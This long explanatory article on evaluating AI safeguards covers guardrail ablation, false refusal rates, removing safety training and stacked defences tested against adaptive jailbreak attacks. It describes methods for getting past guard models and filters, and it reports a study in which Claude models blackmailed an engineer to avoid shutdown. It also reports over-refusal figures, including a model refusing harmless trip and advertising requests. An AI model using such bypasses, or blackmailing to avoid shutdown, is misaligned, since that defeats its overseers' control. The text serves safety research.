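Switching off a single-stage input guardrail is simple, because every request then goes to the model. But many guardrails, including DeepSeek's, have several stages, in which a check that uses little compute passes some cases to one that uses more. Anyone who switches off one stage has to decide what happens to the inputs it would have checked.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş show how much that decision can matter in BARBICAN, a gateway their research group built to screen text passing between a language model and the tools it uses. Its early stages settle the clear cases and send uncertain inputs to an arbitrator, a small classifier. The gateway releases an uncertain input only if the arbitrator labels it benign and further rules allow its release. Otherwise, the gateway blocks it. In a test with 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, 7,453 reached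 the arbitrator.

Researchers use the word "ablation" for four different changes to a stage like this:

- **Deletion** switches the stage off and leaves the rest of the system to deal with its inputs.
- **Constant substitution** keeps the stage and all the rules around it but replaces its verdict with the same answer every time.
- **Repair** corrects a fault in the stage and changes nothing else.
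- **Transplant** puts a different classifier in the stage's place.

The table shows how many of the gateway's 25,000 decisions changed under each.

| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Deletion, with its inputs treated as allowed unless a later stage blocks them | 674 |
| Deletion, with its inputs left unresolved | 135 |
| Deletion, using the gateway's own fallback, which treats a missing verdict as malicious | 12 |
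| Substitution, verdict always "malicious" | 12 |
| Substitution, verdict always "benign" | 140 |
| Repair | 55 |
| Transplant of Prompt Guard 2, a stronger public classifier | 16 |

The three deletions remove the same stage, but the largest number of changed decisions is 56 times the smallest. Someone who ran only the first would credit the arbitrator with detecting 673 attacks. Most of that figure comes from the rule for unresolved inputs, which blocks anything the gateway hasn't cleared. Treating the arbitrator's inputs as allowed exempts them from that rule. A later stage still blocks 6,767 of the 7,453 inputs, but the other 686 get through. The normal system released 12 of those, so 674 decisions change. Under the gateway's own fallback, deleting the arbitrator changes only those 12 decisions. All 12 inputs were attacks, so the system does slightly better without the arbitrator.

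#### The bound

Constant substitution avoids this problem because the inputs stay where they were and the same rules apply to them. It also gives an upper limit on what any classifier in that position could do. Let B be the set of inputs that reach the stage, and let A be the part of B that the system would release after a "benign" verdict. For any two ways of assigning verdicts, v and v′,

number of inputs on which the system decides differently under v and v′ ≤ |A|

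For an input outside B, the system never runs the stage. For an input in B but not in A, the system blocks the input whether the verdict is "malicious" or "benign". Therefore, the verdict can change the outcome only for inputs in A.

The two constant runs measure |A| directly, because "always malicious" blocks every input in A and "always benign" releases every one. The real arbitrator released 12 inputs in A and blocked 140, so |A| = 152. Changing the arbitrator's verdicts could therefore alter at most 152 of the gateway's decisions, about 2% of those on the inputs that reach it.

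A similar argument limits how useful the verdicts can be. Compared with a stage that always returns "malicious", a classifier gains a correct decision each time the gateway releases a harmless input because of its verdict, and loses one each time the gateway releases an attack for the same reason. Its net gain can't exceed the number of harmless inputs in A. In BARBICAN this number was zero, because the release rules would have blocked all of the about 237 harmless inputs that reached the arbitrator, whatever verdict it returned. Even a perfect classifier could therefore make no more correct decisions than a stage that always returns "malicious".

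The bound assumes that the stage doesn't affect inputs outside B, that the release rules use only the classifier's label, not its confidence, and that one decision doesn't affect later ones. It doesn't apply to deletion, which can change the rules for every input in B.

#### Better classifiers in the same place

The repair and the transplant both support this. The arbitrator had been splitting text into tokens incorrectly, which turned one 29-token input into 51 tokens. Fixing this raised its AUC from 0.392 to 0.855. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Yet the whole gateway detected 41 fewer attacks after the repair. The repaired arbitrator answered "benign" about twice as often, and 97% of the inputs it received were attacks, so most of those answers were still wrong.

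Prompt Guard 2 did even better on the arbitrator's inputs, with an AUC of 0.916. It correctly labelled 202 harmless inputs as benign, but the gateway released none of them. When the researchers put the same classifier in an earlier stage, which decides what reaches the arbitrator, 1,015 decisions changed, and the gateway detected more attacks and blocked fewer harmless inputs.

Deletion isn't always this misleading. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a two-stage guardrail made of public classifiers, in which attacks made up 48% of the inputs reaching the second stage. Here, A contained 2,009 inputs, 1,231 of them harmless. Deleting the second stage changed 2,253 or 1,288 decisions, depending on the meaning of "off", while replacing it with each of the two constant verdicts changed 1,288 and 721. The second stage made 519 more correct decisions than the better constant. The large disagreements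 arise when earlier stages pass on almost only attacks, or when most "benign" verdicts have no effect under the release rules.

A result can also go out of date when someone changes a different component. In an earlier version of BARBICAN, A contained 3,309 harmless inputs, but it contained none after the developers cleaned up a separate memory of stored patterns. The arbitrator model was the same in both versions, yet the maximum number of correct decisions its verdicts could add fell from thousands to zero.

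#### A missing run for DeepSeek

The same approach would show which unsafe answers DeepSeek's keyword list misses, a question its comparison leaves open. For its system, B is the set of exchanges that match a keyword. If V3's verdict determines what happens to all of them, A is the same set. Switching risk control off delivered every answer, which is equivalent to fixing V3's verdict at "no violation". Fixing it at "violation" would retract every answer after a keyword match, so any unsafe answers that were still delivered would be ones the keyword list had missed.

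That extra run would show how many of the unsafe answers R1 still gave (8.5% of its answers) were missed by the keyword list and how many V3 wrongly approved. It would also show how many safe answers V3's review keeps that retracting every match would remove. DeepSeek reports no such run, so the 16.7-point reduction in unsafe answers can only be attributed to the keyword list and V3 together.

### What a report on a guardrail should state

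An on-off result is hard to apply elsewhere unless the report states what the guardrail received. A chatbot that looks up documents, for example, can pass its guardrail the question alone or the question with the documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) tested the effect of adding harmless Wikipedia articles to the guardrail's input. With five articles, input guardrails changed their verdict on about 14% of safe questions and a similar share of unsafe ones. The articles tended to push verdicts towards "safe", which prevents some false refusals but lets through more harmful requests.

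A report should mention the limits of commercial filters. Microsoft trained and tested its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. Its detector for instructions hidden in documents works only if the developer marks where each document begins and ends. A tester who leaves out the markers has not tested that detector, even if it is turned on in the settings.

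The report should also describe what happens to a request when the guardrail is off. Microsoft's filters are on by default for most models, so a customer who switches off a separate guardrail may still be using Microsoft's. If blocked requests go to another model, as with Claude Fable, the guardrail's effect also depends on how that model answers. For a guardrail with several stages, the tester should report how many attacks and harmless inputs reach the stage under test, and should run the guardrail both with that stage removed and with it fixed to each of its possible verdicts.

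The false refusal rate should appear beside every attack success rate, measured with the guardrail on and off at the same threshold. Zhang and colleagues found that, on Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety score refused 74–100% of comparable harmless requests. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found that the guardrail raised refusals of XSTest's 250 alarming but harmless requests from 3 to 27. Raising the blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 cut these refusals to 10 (4.0%) but raised the share of harmful prompts answered from 2.4% to 4.6%. A report that gave results at only one of these thresholds could make the same guardrail look strict or lenient.

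Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tested a second check, in which Jev reviewed some of the answers. With the other settings fixed, removing that check increased answers to harmful prompts from 40 to 47 out of 720 and cut refusals of harmless ones from 10 to 4 out of 250. In ordinary use, harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones, so the check would probably cause many more false refusals for each harmful answer it prevented, although ordinary requests are also less likely to trigger the guardrail.

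Testers should choose the threshold on one set of requests and report the results on another. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used 60% of their prompts to pick a threshold that kept false refusals below 10%. On the remaining prompts, the guardrail refused 14 of 100 harmless requests (14%), which could easily happen by chance if the true rate were 10%.

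## Removing safety training

A tester can remove a safety prompt or bypass a guardrail in a minute and restore it just as quickly, but can't switch off safety training in the same way. Safety training adjusts the same weights that encode the model's grammar, knowledge and tendency to answer questions, and a developer can't simply subtract the adjustments that concern safety. To measure what safety training contributes, the tester needs a second model that resembles the first but lacks that training, and every candidate also differs from the first in some other way.

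### Substitutes for a switch

The easiest model without safety training to get is the pretrained checkpoint, which developers of open models often publish. It also lacks everything else that developers add after pretraining, including practice at following instructions and holding a conversation, so comparing it with the fully trained model measures the combined effect of all that later training.

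A helpful-only model follows instructions. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* explains that developers use such models to test for dangerous abilities because safety-trained models often refuse the test questions. But training a model to comply may make it more compliant than a model trained neither to comply nor to refuse. In that case, using it as the baseline would exaggerate the effect of safety training. The paper also found that helpful-only training can cause other problems, though extra training on the model's character can reduce them.

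The cleanest comparison is between two models that start from the same pretrained model and go through the same later training, except that only one is trained on the safety data. The Harvard experiment with RealSafe-R1 did not meet this standard because its two models had different origins.

Safety examples can appear in datasets that are not labelled as safety data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) filtered the instruction-tuning data for Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developer, the non-profit Ai2, publishes its training data and intermediate versions. It removed every example derived from one safety dataset and every reply that opened with a refusal, whatever dataset it came from. When it added its own safety examples, it included short harmless requests with ordinary answers. Without these, nearly every short request in the safety data would have come with a refusal, and the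 model might have learned to refuse short requests. Preference data need the same check, since *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that some pairs in one preference dataset reuse safety prompts even though none of its sources has a safety label.

Removing safety data can also change abilities unrelated to safety. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 reports that leaving the safety prompts out of a trial set of preference data lowered the model's average score on nine general benchmarks from 54.3 to 51.0, and its score on one coding test from 68.5 to 51.0. Leaving out the maths prompts barely changed the average. A tester should therefore compare the ordinary abilities of the models trained with and without the safety data before attributing a difference in refusals to that data.

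Models trained with the same recipe can fail on different attacks, as the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* indicates. Comparing one model trained with the safety data to one trained without it can't separate the effect of the data from this chance variation, so each version needs several training runs with different random seeds.

If the developer has published successive checkpoints from one training run, the tester can use them without training a model. But each training stage teaches many things at once, and safety data may appear in more than one stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the contents of Olmo 3's training sets. Two safety datasets supply about 61,000 of the 2.1 million instruction-tuning examples and about 14,600 of the 150,000 preference pairs, so neither stage contains only safety data or all of it.

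The remaining substitute is a released model whose refusals someone later removed. A tester who uses one should check its accuracy and writing quality as well as its compliance, as *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* does.

A developer can also run the experiment in reverse, by adding safety training to a finished model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 30 requests, half of them harmful, and then sampled eight answers to each of 200 other harmful requests. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while accuracy on a maths test barely changed (93.0% to 92.5%). A more common training method, with 1,000 requests, left the unsafe rate at 15.2%. Each method was run only once, and the same AI judge scored answers in both training and testing, so the improvement may be partly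 specific to that judge.

Safety training can also fail without any warning during training. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts at preference training on a Portuguese-language model, none of which reversed its compliance with harmful requests. The paper warns that the metrics for this kind of training can look perfect even when the model's behavior hasn't changed at all.

### Telling incompetence from refusal

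A pretrained model may not give a harmful answer because it doesn't really answer the question. It might repeat the question, add more questions of the same kind or change the subject. An attack success rate counts all of these responses as safe.

Suppose a pretrained model receives 100 harmful requests. It answers 30 harmfully, refuses 10 and gives irrelevant replies to the other 60. The finished model answers 2 harmfully. The fall of 28 percentage points in attack success could greatly understate what safety training contributed. If instruction tuning without any safety data had turned all 60 irrelevant replies into harmful answers, attack success would have been 90%, and safety training would account for 88 points. If the 60 had split in the same proportion as the other 40, attack success would have been 75% and the effect 73 points. These invented results can't establish which figure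 is right, but they show why a tester should count harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant replies separately, and should also send the pretrained model similar harmless requests to see how often it answers properly.

Latif and colleagues provide some evidence that a pretrained model can seem safer than it is because it answers requests poorly. They tested twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests in 44 categories. The pretrained version gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. Ai2 had also made several versions by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained model without instruction tuning, and the one trained on general chat gave unsafe answers to 55.7%. That training may have made the model more willing to comply, but it is also likely that the pretrained model had been failing at requests it would not have refused.

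The version trained to follow precise instructions gave unsafe answers to only 10.3% of prompts, although its training did not cover safety. So the unsafe rate rose by 17 percentage points in one case and fell by 29 in another without any safety training stage. A tester who saw only the drop could easily mistake it for the effect of safety training.

Broken output can make a model look even safer. Latif and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, until one instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 eventually produced badly degraded text. SORRY-Bench's own grader then found no compliance with harmful requests, down from around 15% at ordinary settings. VibeThinker-3B posed a related problem, because it often ran out of space before reaching a final answer. On AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, 18.3% of the final answers it did give were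 unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered that to 11.7%.

How the tester presents the request also affects the result. A pretrained model has no standard chat format, so the tester has to invent one. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that fixing the first two tokens of the pretrained Olmo-3-7B's answers raised its accuracy on a maths test from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. They also found that different openings produce different patterns of refusal and compliance. Latif and colleagues gave the pretrained Olmo 3 plain text to continue and used chat formats for the later versions, so some of the difference between the versions may come from the format. Testing the pretrained model in several formats would show how much.

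### The 2022 red-teaming comparison

The first large comparison of this kind came from Anthropic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 people to talk to a chatbot and try to make it behave badly. The attackers didn't know which of four kinds of model they were facing:

- The plain model had only pretraining and one example conversation, which showed it how to take part in a dialogue.
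- The prompted model had 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, or further training that imitated their effect.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 candidate replies, and a separate preference model picked the two least harmful to show the attacker.
- The RLHF model started from the prompted model and then learned to write replies that the preference model scored highly.

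Each kind of model came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The plain model was given one example conversation, which let even that model hold a basic one and so reduces the incompetence problem.

After each conversation, the attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The preference model also scored every reply for harmlessness, and the researchers used the worst score in each conversation. Of the 38,961 attacks in the dataset, 17,739 targeted the largest prompted model, because the researchers used those conversations to train the preference model.

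The paper's best-known finding is that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three kinds of model did not. This holds for the harmlessness score, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The score is also partly circular, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge, because RLHF had trained those models to get high scores from the same preference model that then graded them. The attackers' ratings avoid that problem but are noisy. When three other people rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, agreement among all four raters was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and only 0.49 when they chose just between success and failure. The evidence for the finding about size is therefore weaker than the abstract suggests.

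The results for the prompt and for rejection sampling are more reliable because both measures support them. The prompt's 14 example conversations made the model little or no harder to attack than the plain one. This surprised the researchers, whose earlier tests with fixed requests had shown a clear benefit. Rejection sampling made models the hardest to attack overall, though at the largest size RLHF matched it on the harmlessness score. Rejection sampling doesn't change the weights of the model that writes the replies, so it works more like an output guardrail than like safety training. The same preference model could therefore protect a system at least as well by selecting replies as by training the model. However, the researchers thought these models were often harmless because they were evasive, and the comparison didn't include a false refusal rate.

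The finding about prompts does not extend to instruction-tuned models. The later Mistral 7B, for example, refused far more unsafe requests with its safety prompt than without it. Crowdworkers also missed some effective attacks. Anthropic's staff got harmful replies from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack absent from the dataset. The plain model is also no longer a typical baseline, because pretraining data collected after ChatGPT's release can include chatbots' refusals.

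### Olmo 3 stage by stage

Outsiders can now use published checkpoints to test each stage of training separately, which was not possible in the 2022 comparison. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 answered unsafely after each stage, as measured by Latif and colleagues. The Think version reasons at length before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly.

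| Version and latest stage | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, instruction tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, preference training | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, instruction tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, preference training | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from instruction tuning. Ai2 built Instruct on top of the instruction-tuned Think model, so it had two rounds in total. The unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% to 8.9% in the first round and to 3.0% in the second. Because the pretrained model is incompetent, 39.0% is probably lower than the unsafe rate of a model with the same knowledge but no safety data.

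Preference training then raised the unsafe rate in both versions, on both sets of requests. Reinforcement learning lowered it again in three of the four comparisons. Some of these changes are too small to interpret. On SORRY-Bench, reinforcement learning lowered Instruct's unsafe rate by 1.4 points, or about six of the 436 requests. When Latif and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned Instruct model twice at the same settings, they got unsafe rates of 3.0% and 3.9%. The increase from preference training on AILuminate is harder to dismiss as variation between runs, since it was about 50 more unsafe answers among 1,200.

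Ai2's own tests gave different results. The table shows three of its measures for the same two models, each averaged over three runs. Higher is better in every column. The first two columns come from WildJailbreak, a test that phrases both harmful and harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak. The third comes from HarmBench, which mostly uses undisguised requests.

| Version and latest stage | Disguised harmful: refused | Disguised harmless: answered | HarmBench: safe |
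|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, instruction tuning | 80.9% | 88.1% | 87.7% |
| Instruct, preference training | 72.5% | 96.4% | 94.3% |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 98.0% | 94.9% |
| Think, instruction tuning | 23.4% | 99.1% | 67.8% |
| Think, preference training | 27.5% | 98.5% | 72.7% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 39.0% | 98.8% | 75.4% |

For Instruct, preference training and reinforcement learning mainly raised the threshold for refusing requests in a jailbreak's style. These later stages lowered refusals of disguised harmful requests by nearly 12 points, but they also cut false refusals from 11.9% to 2.0%. Of the signal detection measures from the section on safety prompts, c, which measures the threshold, rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and then to 0.8 across the three stages. Over the same stages, d′ rises from 2.1 to 2.4 and then to 2.6, so the model also separated harmful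 from harmless requests a little better each time.

Think started from the opposite extreme, refusing less than a quarter of the disguised harmful requests. Reinforcement learning raised this to 39.0% without adding false refusals, and d′ rose from 1.6 to 2.0. Because reinforcement learning lowered refusals in Instruct but raised them in Think, it is hard to say what it contributes to safety in general. Ai2 describes Instruct's data at this stage as general chat, maths and code, so the change in its refusals may be a side effect.

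The trade-off is much larger in the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, which Ai2 released as Olmo 3.1. Preference training cut its refusal rate on disguised harmful requests from 83.5% to 51.5% and raised its answer rate on disguised harmless ones from 86.9% to 99.6%, so both rates are needed to judge the stage.

The two sets of tests also gave opposite results for preference training. After this stage, both Olmo 3 versions were safer on HarmBench but less safe on SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The two sets use different requests and graders, and the reports don't contain enough detail to tell which of these explains the discrepancy. A claim that a training stage improved safety should therefore name the test used.

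Some of the gap between Think and Instruct may come from reasoning itself, regardless of how Ai2 trained the two models. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights in both cases. Turning it on raised the rate of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the smallest increase was not statistically significant.

Training for other purposes can undo earlier safety training. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models and found that those trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers were consistently less safe than the models they had started from. A company that fine-tunes a model may unintentionally remove some of the model's safety training, so it should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

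### How much safety pretraining supplies

Some pretrained models refuse harmful requests without any safety training. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the pretrained models it tested refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. Their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that pretraining supplied about half of the chat models' refusals of harmful requests. The pretrained models' low refusal rate on harmless requests suggests that they were not refusing at random, since they would then have refused both kinds equally.

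Base models' refusals may come from chatbot transcripts in their pretraining data, in which case the models have in effect already had some safety training. *Base LLMs refuse too* checked this by examining LLaMA 1, whose data predate ChatGPT. In two newer models, chat training had strengthened a refusal mechanism already present after pretraining, but the evidence suggested that this was not the case in LLaMA 1. The post's comments also mention a test of Pythia 12B, another model with older data, which refused 13% of harmful requests. Chatbot transcripts therefore probably explain many of the refusals in newer models, but not all.

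These models had no safety instructions, but the tests still contained cues to refuse. Each request appeared in a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and assistants in many kinds of text decline improper requests. Adding an introduction that described a helpful, detailed and polite assistant raised Pythia's refusal rate from 13% to 100%, even though the introduction didn't mention harm. Many of the replies were what the author called "incompetent refusals", and in other tests the model often wrote nonsense. A tester would have to read the replies to tell how much of that 100% reflected any recognition of harm.

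Developers can also put refusals into the pretraining data deliberately. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) took web pages that a classifier had rated as seriously harmful and rewrote them as dialogues in which an assistant acknowledges a request and explains why it is inappropriate. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested a related method that adds reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any instruction tuning, 9.89% of attacks succeeded against an ordinary pretrained model, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% against two versions with the added reflections. The ordinary model's low rate may partly reflect incompetence, but all three models had this limitation, so the differences between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves.

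Pretraining for safety can also cause false refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* gives examples from SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*. SafeLM refused a request about a trip to Japan on the grounds that a Shakespearean style was inappropriate for the subject, and it refused to design a diaper advertisement because the product was for children.

Pretraining data can still affect refusals after all the later stages of training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varied only the data at the end of pretraining, then gave every model identical instruction tuning and preference training. Differences of 12 to 13 points remained on XSTest's unsafe requests. Two finished models may therefore refuse at different rates even though their developers used the same safety training. And if a developer adds safety data during pretraining, comparing the pretrained and finished models will miss that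 part of the safety training.

### Not knowing and declining

A model can also fail to give harmful help because it lacks the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce this ignorance by removing text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data.

The filter starts with a list of technical terms. It keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them, which was 91.6% of pretraining documents. The stricter version discards all the rest. The other version does the same except in the last part of the training data, where a small classifier checks the flagged documents and the filter keeps those classified as harmless. This roughly halves the share removed from that part. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

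The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, which served as a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps of such training. This resistance matters most for models whose weights are public, since anyone can retrain them.

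The models had no instruction tuning, and the test measured whether they knew the answers, not whether they would refuse to give them. The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers included it in the question, so a filtered model with access to a search engine could look up what it had never learned and pass it on. Adding a safeguard after pretraining helped with this, but no combination that the researchers tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

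A low attack success rate can mean that a model refuses harmful requests or that it lacks the knowledge to fulfill them. A tester can separate the two with a knowledge test like the one O'Brien and colleagues used, or by supplying the relevant facts and seeing whether the model then helps. Between instruction tuning and the end of training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model's safety score on HarmBench rose from 67.8% to 75.4%, even though it also answered more questions correctly on a similar test of dangerous knowledge, where its error rate fell from 46.4% to 42.7%. Ai2's overall safety score counts a lower error rate on that test as a loss of safety, so a gain in knowledge can partly offset an improvement in refusals in the average.

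Knowledge may also be easier to turn on and off than refusal. In 2026, Anthropic described a method that confines dual-use knowledge to separate modules within a model, which a developer can switch on or off. A tester could then compare the same model with and without the knowledge, but both versions would still have the refusal training.

### Which safety training carries over

Some components of safety training work better than others in situations that the training data didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these components on older Claude models. The tests put the model in charge of a fictional task and gave it a chance to do something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They measure how a model acts on its own, not whether it refuses harmful requests, so the results can't be converted into attack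 success rates.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools to carry out a task. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that in unfamiliar situations the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining, perhaps including science fiction about rogue AIs. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

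The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which it had not misbehaved, but this lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the model to explain its ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%. The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts, so the better result came from how the responses explained that behavior.

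Training on a different kind of problem, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice, worked even better. Training on only 3 million tokens of this data matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. It also did better on a broader automated audit of the model's behavior, where the test-like dilemmas had helped much less.

The researchers also tested the effect of removing individual steps from the process that produced the advice data. Normally, Claude reviewed each response against its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave, and rewrote it. The trained model misbehaved in 19% of the tests without this rewriting step, compared with about 1% with it. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%. These results suggest that the number of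 safety examples is a poor guide to how much they contribute.

Another experiment trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, instead of on conversations. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The experiment started from a pretrained model, so its figures aren't comparable with the 22% for the finished Sonnet 4. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations also produced a small improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

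A tester who removes one component of safety training should test the resulting model both on situations similar to those in the removed data and on different ones, because results from the first may not carry over to the second. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

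## Testing the layers together against an attacker who adapts

Developers stack safety layers, hoping each will catch some of what the others miss. Engineers call this defence in depth, and OpenAI lists it as a core principle of its safety work, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). If the layers fail independently, their miss rates multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses 60% of attacks, an input filter that stops 70% and an output filter that stops 50%. Together they would let through 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, of attacks. The book also warns that layers tend to fail together if they are built from the same family of models or miss attacks in the same language. An attacker who knows the layers can also look for requests that all of them miss.

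### When miss rates multiply

Suppose two layers check the same requests. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful requests that each one misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is exactly

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each layer misses 20%, the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. With ρ = 0, 4% of requests get past both layers. With ρ = 0.5, the share is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. The second layer still cuts the miss rate from 20% to 12%, but someone who assumed independence would have expected 4%. With ρ = 1, the miss rate stays at 20%, so the second layer adds nothing.

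When two layers have different miss rates, ρ can't reach 1. For layers that miss 5% and 20%, the highest possible value is about 0.46. At that value, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so the pair still misses 5%. A correlation that looks moderate can therefore mean that the weaker layer adds nothing.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such overlaps on 560 agent actions that a safety check should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.2%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, which for two equally accurate layers is ln(joint miss rate) / ln(individual miss rate), or about 1.3 for these judges. Pairing judges from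 different companies gave similar values.

A list of 174 text patterns worked better in combination with a judge. The list missed 13.4% of the actions by itself, but the list and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying their separate miss rates. Layers that work in very different ways may therefore fail almost independently. Such layers can still be weak. The same list missed 53% of the harmful actions in a set about cloud services, which it wasn't written to cover. Improving one layer also doesn't always improve the stack. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the list's own misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

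This test did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks. Yang warns that someone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them, so the 1.3% does not measure how well the pair would withstand a deliberate attack.

### Three meanings of "both layers fail"

Once the attacker adapts, Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a statement that two layers "fail together" can refer to three different quantities:

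- the share of harmful requests that an attacker can get past each layer in separate attacks, using different wording for each if necessary
- the share of exact texts that get past both layers, which is the quantity the formula gives
- the share of harmful requests that succeed when an attacker targets the complete system

An invented example shows how much these two quantities can differ. One filter blocks odd strings of characters and another blocks smooth, persuasive prose. In a test of 100 requests, an attacker who faces only the first filter succeeds on all of them by using prose, and an attacker who faces only the second succeeds on all of them by using odd strings. Every request can get past each filter separately, so the first quantity is 100%. No text from either attack gets past both filters, so the second quantity is zero. An attacker who faces both filters needs some other kind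 of wording, and a tester can't determine from either figure whether it exists for all of the requests or for none.

Layers can also change what later layers receive. If one layer rewrites the request, the next receives the rewritten text, so testing both layers on the original will not show how the assembled system behaves.

### Seven safeguards, one at a time

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and then around Llama-2-7b-chat. They used 100 harmful requests and repeated each attack in three independent runs. The safeguards were:

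- a safety prompt that encourages refusals
- a guard model that checks both the request and the answer
- a filter for improbable text
- a filter for unusual tokens
- two probes that read the model's activations, one at an early layer of the network and one at a middle layer
- a wrapper that sends the model several slightly scrambled copies of the request and returns an answer of the majority type, refusal or compliance

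The table gives attack success on Vicuna with one safeguard at a time. The optimised search recombined fluent sentences to disguise each request. In the last column, a second language model read Vicuna's replies and rewrote the request. Both attacks used knowledge of which safeguard was in place to search for a way past it.

| Safeguard | Plain request | Fixed string added | Optimised search | Rewriting by a model |
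|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% | 74% | 22% |
| Safety prompt | 3% | 13% | 75% | 7% |
| Guard model | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |
| Improbable-text filter | 7% | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Unusual-token filter | 7% | 32% | 74% | 24% |
| Early probe | 3% | 32% | 75% | 21% |
| Middle probe | 3% | 29% | 73% | 21% |
| Scrambling wrapper | 3% | 5% | 65% | 19% |

The safety prompt's add-one effect was 4 percentage points on plain requests, 19 against the fixed string, nothing against the optimised search and 15 against the rewriting model. The prompt and the model were the same in all four cases, so a claim that a safety prompt "adds 19 points" means little without a description of the attack. Attack success rose by 1 point under the optimised search, but this doesn't show that the prompt helped the attacker, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts that had already worked on the unprotected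 model and so involved more searching in total.

The guard model stopped the optimised search almost completely but let through 19% of the rewritten requests. The number of attempts can't explain this difference, because the rewriting attacker tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request and the optimised search tried 720. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard classified the recombined sentences as an attempted jailbreak, whereas the rewriting model produced wordings that looked harmless.

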